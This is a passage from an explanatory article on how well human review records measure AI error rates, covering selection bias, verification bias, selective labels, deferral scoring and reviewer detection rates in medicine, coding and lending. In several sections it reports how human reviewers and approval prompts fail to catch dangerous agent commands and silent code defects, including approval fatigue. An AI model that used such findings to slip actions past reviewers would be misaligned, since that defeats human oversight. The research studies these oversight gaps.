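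Panel errors also distort the AI's score. When Huh and colleagues replaced the confirmed diagnoses with various kinds of expert labels, the AI's sensitivity appeared 4 to 15 percentage points too high and its specificity 10 to 18 points too low. If the panel and the AI both miss a cancer, the AI gets credit for correctly clearing the patient. If the AI finds a cancer that the panel missed, that counts as a false alarm. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier version of the same product. Its AUC was 0.77 when the labels came from CT scans and 0.87 when they included only abnormalities that radiologists could clearly see on the X-ray.

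A single expert is the weakest of these sources but by far the cheapest. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* relied on one ophthalmologist with over 15 years of experience. If that doctor missed as much as the individual specialists in Krause and colleagues' study, many of the AI's apparent false alarms could have been real disease. The doctor did at least grade the images without seeing the AI's answers, which a clinician signing off an AI draft can't do.

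### Comparing two versions case by case

Fixed cases make it possible to compare two versions pair by pair. Suppose an old version gets 100 of 2,000 test cases wrong and a new one gets 80 wrong. Their answers might break down like this:

| | New version wrong | New version right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Old version right | 10 | 1,890 | 1,900 |
| Total | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |

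McNemar's test leaves out the 70 cases that both versions got wrong and the 1,890 that both got right, because they don't help to decide which version is better. Of the remaining 40 cases, the new version got 30 right and the old version got the other 10. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 450 tries.

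If the same error counts came from two separate months of live traffic, with 2,000 outputs a month and every one correctly labeled, there would be no pairs to compare, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The evidence would be much weaker, even though the error rates are the same, because variation between the two months' cases would make the difference between the versions harder to detect.

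A paired comparison needs fewer cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 1,600 paired cases if the versions overlap as in the table. If it compared separate months, it would need about 6,700 labelled outputs from each, or about 13,500 in total. If it had only override rates, from reviewers like those in the earlier examples, it would need nearly 28,000 outputs from each month.

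Much of this saving depends on the versions failing on the same cases, as successive versions of one system often do. If their errors were unrelated, the paired test would need about 6,700 cases. The saving is also smaller for free-text answers, because experts must judge both versions' answers to every case. Live outputs may take little extra effort to collect if people are reviewing them anyway. But if the kind of work coming in changes between the two months, a larger sample of live traffic can't correct for it, a problem that a fixed set doesn't have.

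Bilimoria and colleagues compared their general calculator with an older one designed only for colon surgery, scoring both on the same 88,334 colon operations. The specialised calculator did slightly better overall. The general one tended to predict slightly higher risks, which made it less accurate for patients who had no complications and more accurate for those who did. If each calculator had been scored on a different group of patients, differences between the groups could have produced this pattern.

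### Including rare failures on purpose

Because random samples easily miss rare failures, live traffic is a particularly inefficient way to rule them out. Suppose reviewers find no failures in *n* randomly chosen outputs. As before, the chance of this at a true failure rate of *r* is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the bound is

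*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers find no failures in 300 outputs, they can rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, they would need to find none in about 30,000 outputs, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes per output. One failure among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. These figures also hold only if reviewers notice every failure. If they would catch only 40% of failures, they would need to find none in 75,000 outputs to justify the same conclusion.

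A test-set maker can look for dangerous situations directly. Suppose an ambient scribe might confuse two drugs with similar names, and both drugs come up in one consultation in 1,000. A random sample of 30,000 notes would include only about 30 such consultations. The maker could instead search old recordings for 300 of them. If the scribe handles all 300 correctly, its failure rate in this situation is probably below 1%, so the mistake should affect fewer than one consultation in 100,000. Random review would need about 300,000 clean outputs to support the same conclusion. The calculation works only if the 300 recordings resemble the consultations the scribe will process, and the maker has to think of the possible confusion before searching for it.

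Medical test sets show why this matters even for failures that are not especially rare. Gulshan and colleagues had 8,788 gradable images in their main set, but only 683 were referable, so their 95% confidence interval was wider for sensitivity (87.5% to 92.7%) than for specificity (97.8% to 98.5%). Kim and colleagues found cancer in only 24 of 5,887 consecutive people from health-screening clinics. Huh and colleagues had more than twice as many cancer cases in a set of 100 X-rays because they selected half the patients for having cancer.

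A test set enriched in this way no longer shows how often a problem occurs in use. Suppose an AI detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. In a set where half the patients have cancer, about 95% of its warnings are correct. Among people like those in Kim and colleagues' clinics, where 0.4% had cancer, only about 7% would be. Evaluators can correct for this difference if they know how common the disease is and the detection and false-alarm rates carry over, though wrong labels or outdated cases can distort those rates too. They can't get the disease's frequency, or the one-in-1,000 figure in the drug example, from the enriched set, so they need a representative sample of real cases.

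## Which outputs reach a reviewer

The cases in a review record are real, but they are rarely a representative sample. An output reaches a reviewer because of something like a low confidence score, an automated flag, a complaint, an appeal, or a rule that people must check every large payment. If the selected outputs are more or less likely to be wrong than the rest, their error rate will differ from the system's overall error rate, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. To isolate the effect of selection, the examples in this section assume perfect reviewers unless otherwise noted.

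### Reviewing the least confident outputs

In the earlier example, a system produced 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers saw them all. Suppose instead that the company has time to review only the 2,000 outputs with the lowest confidence scores, and that these contain 300 of the errors. The reviewers find an error rate of 15%, three times the true rate of 5%. The other 200 errors are among the 8,000 unreviewed outputs, where the error rate is 2.5%.

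Dividing the 300 errors by all 10,000 outputs gives 3%, which is the true error rate only if all 8,000 unreviewed outputs are correct. If they are all wrong, the true rate is 83%. Without information about the unreviewed outputs, the company can't narrow this range.

The 15% also depends on where the company sets its confidence threshold. The errors might be distributed like this:

| Least confident outputs reviewed | Errors found | Error rate among reviewed outputs | Errors among unreviewed outputs |
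|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 | 25% | 375 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 300 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 0 |

If the company hires more reviewers and goes from checking 1,000 outputs to checking 4,000, its measured error rate will halve even though the system hasn't changed. An improvement can even look like a decline. For example, a new version might make only 400 errors in 10,000 outputs but assign higher confidence scores. If 500 outputs now fall below the old threshold and 100 of them are wrong, the measured error rate rises from 15% to 20%, although the true rate has fallen from 5% to 4%.

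A high error rate among reviewed outputs may mean that the selection is working. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it is wrong about half the time on cases it scores near 0.5, and Muric and Minton would send those cases to people first when the aim is overall accuracy. They point out that the choice changes if the aim is a high F1, a score that combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. The best cut-off is then half of the highest achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5, and the most useful cases to review may no longer be centred on 0.5. Two companies with different goals could therefore run the same classifier on the same cases and record different error rates among reviewed outputs.

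Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found that the same threshold can select very different numbers of outputs depending on how a model is set up. Yorke set up GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in eight ways to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. All eight matched the human coders' labels about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. But a rule that sent every output scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged from 0.9% of outputs in one setup to 41.0% in another.

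In the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. Yorke's figures imply that the model disagreed with the human coders on about 55% of the flagged outputs, compared with 30% of all outputs. By the same figures, about a third of the disagreements were in outputs the rule did not flag. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rule missed nearly all of the disagreements. This may be partly due to how Yorke extracted the scores, which could come from a point in the text before the final answer. The routing was hypothetical, so the experiment measures which outputs would reach reviewers but not what the reviewers would decide.

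Confidence scores give a reliable estimate of the errors in unreviewed outputs only if the scores are accurate. Muric and Minton estimated errors this way in their January 2026 paper on their own entity-resolution system, which decides whether two records refer to the same thing. They had no reference labels, so they assumed that the system's probabilities were accurate and simulated the right answers from them. They also assumed that reviewers were perfect. The simulation gave an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of record pairs going to reviewers. However, a system that gave wrong answers high confidence scores could get an equally good result. If its scores implied an error rate of 0.5% among unreviewed pairs, the simulation would give 0.5% even if the true rate was 5%.

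Muric and Minton acknowledge this and say the exercise is meant to show that their method runs on real data. They explain that production systems with human review are usually proprietary and companies rarely release labelled audit data. Outsiders therefore have little evidence on how errors in real systems divide between the outputs people check and the ones they don't.

### Flags, complaints, appeals and high stakes

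Many AI systems flag cases for people to check. In the earlier cancer-screening example, where 0.4% of people had the disease, the AI was wrong about only 5% of the people it screened, but doctors who checked only its warnings would find about 93% of those warnings wrong. Yet the doctors' figures would leave out the cancers the AI missed, which are probably its most serious errors.

Checking only the flagged cases can also make a system look better than it is, if it raises few false alarms but misses a lot. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports audits of labels that an AI model gave to LinkedIn records for use in a statistical analysis. Readers worked blind and then reconciled their answers on 650 records, including some that the AI had not flagged. There were an estimated 21 misses for every false positive, and the misses accounted for about 91% of the bias in the analysis (90% interval: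 57% to 99%). Checking only the flagged records would have found none of those misses. When the labelling also used a rule about location, there were about four misses per false positive, and the misses accounted for roughly half the bias.

Disagreement between models can also be used to flag outputs for review. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups gave the same label to 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, but the human coders had chosen a different label for 191 of these. Flagging only disputed questions would miss all 191, which make up more than half of the default setup's disagreements with the coders. Scoring only the undisputed questions raised the default setup's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed.

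Complaints come from users who notice an error and care enough to report it. The error rate among outputs that draw complaints will therefore usually be higher than the system's overall error rate, while justified complaints as a share of all outputs will usually be lower than it. Some kinds of error hardly appear in complaints at all, such as overly large refunds, which customers have little reason to report. The number of complaints can also change for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as a more prominent complaint button.

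Appeals have similar problems and take more effort. In the Medicare Advantage figures quoted earlier, about 81% of appealed denials were reversed, but only 9% of all denials were. People with a strong case and good paperwork are probably more likely to appeal, so 81% probably overstates the share of all denials that were wrong. But others with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know they can, so 9% is probably too low. Neither figure covers treatments the insurer wrongly approved, because patients don't appeal approvals.

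Organisations may also choose cases by what is at stake. Yorke notes that UK guidance describes sending sensitive outputs, as well as uncertain ones, to trained reviewers. Choosing cases this way could bias the measured error rate in either direction. For example, large insurance claims may be more complicated than small ones, which would raise the rate, or they may come with better documents, which would lower it. If an insurer reviews every claim above a fixed amount, the rate is at least accurate for claims above that amount. If staff pick whichever cases seem important, the rate may not be accurate for any group an evaluator could define.

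### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure how accurate a screening test is. They need a definitive result for each patient, but doctors seldom order a biopsy after a normal scan. Calculating accuracy from only the patients who had a biopsy introduces verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a method to correct for it in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary cancer screening programme for 500 people:

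| | Screened | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It cleared only 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. Begg and Greenes's method assumes that the remaining patients have cancer as often as the biopsied patients with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100. One in eight of those with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is

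(100 × 50/75) ÷ (100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40) ≈ 67/117 ≈ 57%

and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan had seemed good at finding cancer but prone to false alarms, when in fact it missed many cancers and raised few false alarms.

The correction works only if nothing except the scan result affects who gets a biopsy. Suppose doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms. Fewer than one in eight of the other 360 would then have cancer, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. Newer methods estimate each missing result from everything on record about the patient, but they can't allow for unrecorded reasons for choosing who gets a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that researchers can't test for such reasons with the data they have.

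De Groot and colleagues explain that if only the test result determines which patients get verified, the verified patients alone give an unbiased estimate of the share of abnormal results that are correct. If doctors also use other information about the patient to decide, even that estimate may be wrong. Complaints and appeals resemble the second case, because whether someone files one depends on how much they knew, how badly the decision affected them and how persistent they were.

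Even when the assumption holds, the correction may depend on a handful of patients. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% received the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. By their calculation, that is no more precise than a study of about 100 people in which everyone received it. They also found a published study of home swabs for cervical cancer whose corrected sensitivity of 100% would have fallen to 70% with a single missed case.

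A company that reviews only its 2,000 least confident outputs has even less evidence about the rest, because it has no equivalent of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan. For the other 8,000 outputs, the formula would divide zero errors by zero reviewed outputs, so it couldn't produce an estimate unless someone also checked some of them, ideally by random audit.

Adding more reviewers or models doesn't necessarily reveal everything that was missed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares how well people and language models pick out relevant papers for a literature review. The researchers verified that 316 papers were eligible, but they did not determine the eligibility of every paper the workflows had rejected. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 papers that none of the four original workflows had put forward, and it is not known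 whether these are eligible. If all 13 are, a workflow that found all 316 verified papers detected 96% of the eligible papers rather than 100%. Even that figure would leave out any eligible papers that every workflow missed.

### When the decision prevents the outcome

Doctors could, in principle, still biopsy the patients who were not biopsied at first, but sometimes a decision prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem, using bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges may also notice things in the courtroom that never enter the data, so a jailed defendant may differ from a released one with an identical file.

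Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges receive similar cases, and one releases 90 of every 100 defendants while the other releases 80. Researchers know what happened to the lenient judge's 90, so they can let an algorithm choose ten of them to jail and compare the failures among the remaining 80 with those among the stricter judge's 80. The method can't evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, because nobody knows how those extra defendants would have behaved.

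D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted to use machine learning in small-scale lending. When a loan officer had approved someone the AI would have refused, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid. But when the officer had refused someone the AI would have approved, there was no loan to repay, so the record showed that the officer and the AI disagreed but not which of them was right.

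D'Amour's article is a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who calculated how much such data can establish. If a lender randomly assigns applications to officers with or without AI advice, it can estimate how much the advice improves or worsens their decisions. For an AI deciding alone, it can calculate only a range of possible results. The width of the range depends on how many applicants the officers refused but the AI would have approved. If there are 100, approving them could add anywhere from zero to 100 defaults. Using data from both groups of officers narrows the range, since each group supplies some outcomes that the other lacks.

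The usual statistical corrections require every case to have had some chance of receiving a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because loan applicants whom every officer would refuse never appear in the repayment data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still assumes, for its exact results, that every kind of case has a real chance of selection, and also that no unrecorded information affects both the selection and the outcome. When decision-makers do use unrecorded information, it offers partial results for only some ways of counting errors.

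With a fixed confidence threshold, the 8,000 unreviewed outputs also had no chance of being labeled. Unlike the lender, the company can still check whether those outputs were right if it has kept the evidence.

### Counting a deferral as correct

Ordinary accuracy treats a wrong answer the same whether or not the system marked it as doubtful. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes counting an appropriate deferral to a person as correct, so that only confident wrong answers are failures. The score still covers all cases, including those that nobody reviews. In the 10,000-output example, ordinary accuracy is 95%. If all 2,000 deferrals count as appropriate, the new score is 98%, because the 300 deferred errors no longer count against the system and only the 200 confident errors do.

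The paper tests the idea by having six AI models decide which of 2,729 studies from five systematic-review datasets were relevant. The model that ranked first under ordinary scoring, which put most weight on finding relevant studies, was among the weakest under the new scoring. It had found many relevant studies by confidently including too many studies overall, and it almost never deferred. The model with the most accurate confidence scores came first on every new measure, and the ranking held at all confidence thresholds.

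This corrects a flaw in ordinary scoring, which gives developers no reason to make a system defer the cases it is likely to get wrong. But it doesn't reveal the errors in unreviewed outputs. A review record doesn't contain reference labels for the 8,000 confident outputs, and without those labels no one can know that 200 are wrong.

The score also depends on the threshold. Deferring 4,000 outputs instead of 2,000 would raise it from 98% to 99% without changing the underlying answers. Deferring everything would give a perfect score, unless the definition of "appropriate" ruled that out. Evaluators would therefore need to know the share of cases deferred as well as the score. They would also need to know what share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers caught only 40%, as in the first example, 180 of the 300 deferred errors would get through, and 3.8% of released outputs would be wrong instead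 of 2%.

### Why companies target review anyway

Supporters of targeted review can reply that it is meant to find errors and does so well. In the running example, reviewing the 2,000 least confident outputs finds 300 errors, while reviewing 2,000 at random would find about 100. At ten minutes per output, that is 0.9 errors an hour instead of 0.3. A team with a fixed number of reviewers and a product to fix would be foolish to find two-thirds fewer errors in exchange for a better estimate of the error rate.

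*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports an even larger advantage for image segmentation, in which software assigns each pixel to an object or region. Reviewing the most suspect 25% of pixels removed about 80% of the errors, while a random 25% would have contained about 25% of them. Another selection rule removed about 55% of the errors with roughly half as much review. But the benefit depended heavily on how the software estimated its uncertainty. With a different estimation method, reviewing 25% of the pixels removed only 42% of the errors.

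Expanding review also brings diminishing returns. In the threshold table, reviewers find 125 errors in the first 500 outputs they check but only 100 in the last 6,000. A company could reasonably stop long before the end of that review, but the errors it misses will be the ones with high confidence scores, and spending more time on the low-confidence outputs won't uncover them. If the scores are badly wrong for one type of case, the repair team may never learn that those cases are a problem.

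Targeted review can still measure how common errors are, provided that every output has a known chance of review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a model to choose which content to label, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, an error in an output with a one-in-20 chance of review would count as 20 errors in the estimate.

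## How often reviewers notice a wrong output

Reviewers miss errors, and an ordinary review record doesn't show how many. To measure the detection rate, researchers either give reviewers outputs that the researchers know are wrong or recheck finished work against the original evidence. In four recent experiments with known errors, reviewers caught between 14% and 44% of them.

### Experiments with known errors

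The largest of these experiments concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which in manual mode asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers working on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and the dangerous command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, which judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

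The testers added very little to the classifier. The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so blocking those as well would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had a reason to present manual review unfavourably. The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Developers at work could well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better before their approvals were good evidence that a command was safe.

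In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but most commands are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but a user may reject a plan simply because they want something different, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often plans are wrong. The data also omit actions that users chose not to review, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

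Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for its testers. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in their study of *EduPanel*, an automated judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos by themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

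The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. Four points is the full width of the scale, so the experts missed 45% of the errors that replaced the best possible score with the worst, or the reverse. The researchers had discarded eight planted errors, for example because nobody could have verified them from the video. The errors an automated judge makes by itself may be harder to catch.

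In the running example, reviewers like these would catch 220 of the 500 errors but also reject 950 correct outputs, which would put the override rate at 11.7%.

The result also depends on which of the reviewer's actions the system stores. The experts changed their own scores in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct AI score. An expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to move their own score towards it, so these similar rates don't necessarily show carelessness. But a company that stored only the changes would see almost no difference between wrong and correct outputs. The agreement ratings separated them fairly well.

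Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients missed even more. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary-care physicians received 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians rated the drafts trustworthy and 75% rated them safe to use. Anyone judging the software by these ratings would have thought better of it than the edits justified.

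Programmers did slightly better in *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. In the instructions, the researchers warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average.

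Participants also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have identified the bad approvals. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have helped a little more. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

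### Dictated notes, where people removed most of the errors

These results seem hard to reconcile with the earlier figure from *For the record*, that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That figure comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes from two American health systems. Doctors dictated the notes, software transcribed the recordings, professional transcriptionists edited the text, and the doctors reviewed and signed it. The researchers made a new transcript of each recording, playing it repeatedly and at different speeds, and compared every version of the note with that transcript.

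The percentages are shares of notes, not of errors. A note counted if it had at least one error that could plausibly affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

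The transcriptionists' edits reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors' review then cut the remainder by about half. For errors of all kinds, the transcriptionists' reduction was 94% and the doctors' was 29%. A doctor using an AI scribe has no transcriptionist, so the doctors' figures are the more relevant comparison.

The two groups had different tasks, however. Editing was the transcriptionists' job, they worked from the recording, and the software's text had about seven errors in every 100 words. The doctors received text with about one error in every 240 words, all of which a professional editor had missed. The doctors caught only half of the serious errors, but this doesn't prove that they were worse at finding errors.

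But some doctors clearly read very little before signing. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a conspicuous blank for the doctor to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still contained these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

Even people whose only task was to find errors disagreed about them. Two annotators independently marked up 33 of the notes. Both found the same 171 errors, but another 158 were found by only one of them. Most of these were small changes to ordinary words, though about a fifth concerned clinical information. A careful recheck by one person can therefore also underestimate the number of errors.

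### Fatigue and lack of time

In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may be only part of the cause, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Testers who quickly approved everything may also have been more likely to reach the later prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

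The late-session figure is barely above 3%, the share of all permission prompts that ordinary users reject. The two groups are not directly comparable, but if the same reviewers rejected 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones, their verdicts would contain almost no information about which commands were dangerous.

Reviewers may also lack the time to check properly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions that receive too many AI-written submissions, expresses the limit as

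*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review one properly and *C* is the reviewer time available. Proper review of 10,000 outputs at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours. A team with 500 hours must either leave 7,000 outputs unreviewed or spend three minutes on each. If it chooses the second option, the record will still show 10,000 reviews.

Naito cites research on patent examiners as evidence that less time makes reviewers more lenient. After promotions that reduced the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents. The patents they granted were also less likely to be valid. Someone who looked only at the approval rate might have concluded that the applications had improved.

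In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, but they also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing (62%, against 43%), which would fit with more reading and thinking. Activity is therefore a poor sign of careful review, and software that logs only clicks and keystrokes could miss the most useful part of a review. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones either.

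### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It is well known from airport baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which university students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. Before each block of images, the students learned what share were blasts. As blasts became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When blasts made up 10% of the images, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

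These students were labelling images, not checking an AI's work, but reviewers of a good AI system face a similar problem because most of what they see is correct. In most of the experiments above, errors were much more common than they would be in a system that is wrong 5% of the time. Biro and colleagues put errors in four of 18 drafts, Dong and colleagues altered 34 of 120 scores, and four of the six coding tasks had either a silent defect or one that made the automatic checks fail. Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous prompt per session, had the lowest detection rate. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference in detection rates to how rare the errors were, but the higher rates probably overstate how often reviewers notice errors in everyday work.

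Asking several people to vote may make the problem worse. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each image and found that, when blasts made up 10% of the images, the vote missed more of them than the average student did. This happens because a majority is usually wrong when each member is usually wrong. In the running example, where reviewers catch 40% of errors, a majority vote of three would catch

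3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%

and a majority of seven would catch 29%, assuming that all errors are equally hard to spot and that reviewers miss them independently. Overriding an output whenever any of three reviewers objects would do much better, catching 78% of errors while raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 3%. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because some errors are hard for everyone, as the coding task with a detection rate of 8% suggests.

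The detection rate can also depend on what reviewers have recently seen, even when the outputs they review stay the same. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. One-third of the images came with feedback on the right answer, and the rest were the images the platform supposedly needed labels for. Blasts always made up 20% of the images without feedback. When blasts also made up 20% of the feedback images, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the images without feedback. When blasts made up half of the feedback images, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

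Dissanayake and colleagues found a possible short-term version of this. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. This is weak evidence, because the second group contained six people and the overall detection rate was about the same before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, one obvious AI mistake may make a reviewer more attentive for only a few minutes.

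The prevalence effect also complicates comparing two versions of a system. The earlier formula uses the same reviewer detection rate for both. If the new version makes fewer errors and reviewers become less watchful as a result, the override rate will fall by more than the formula predicts.

### Omissions

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a doctor dictated a prescription for the opioid oxycodone, 5 mg every four hours as needed for pain, and the software dropped "as needed". The remaining sentence was still a normal prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored the missing words. To notice the error, the doctor would have had to remember the original instruction or compare the note with the recording.

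*For the record* cites research that found omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in consultation transcripts. About one in six of these omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The paper also warns that a fluent note may get less scrutiny than a rough draft. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no studies that directly tested whether the fluency of generative AI makes people more likely to accept its mistakes.

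Omissions are harder to see than false statements, so a change in the kinds of errors can look like a change in their number. Suppose the 500 errors in the running example consist of 250 false statements, of which reviewers catch 60%, and 250 omissions, of which they catch 20%. Together they catch 200, or 40%. A new version still makes 500 errors, but 125 are false statements and 375 are omissions. Reviewers now catch 150 errors, and with the same 95 false alarms, the override rate falls from 2.95% to 2.45%.

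### Differences between reviewers

Reviewers also vary in skill. In the coding study, self-described Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that knowing the subject helps more than being used to the tool.

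General tests of skill may not reveal who is good at catching AI errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. The displayed suggestion probably caused much of the drop, but it swayed the most experienced readers much less.

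A weak reviewer may also override a system that is right. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on a study in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test. Scores varied widely, and the highest scorers' judgments were the closest to those of facial-recognition software. A low scorer who rejects a match proposed by the software may therefore well be wrong. David Dobolyi, the study's lead author, argues that organisations should measure their reviewers' performance, just as they measure an AI model's.

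Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all lack the same knowledge. One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. EduPanel had flagged the mistake. In a review record, the experts' unanimous approval would look like very strong evidence that the output was correct.

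### Reading a fall in the override rate

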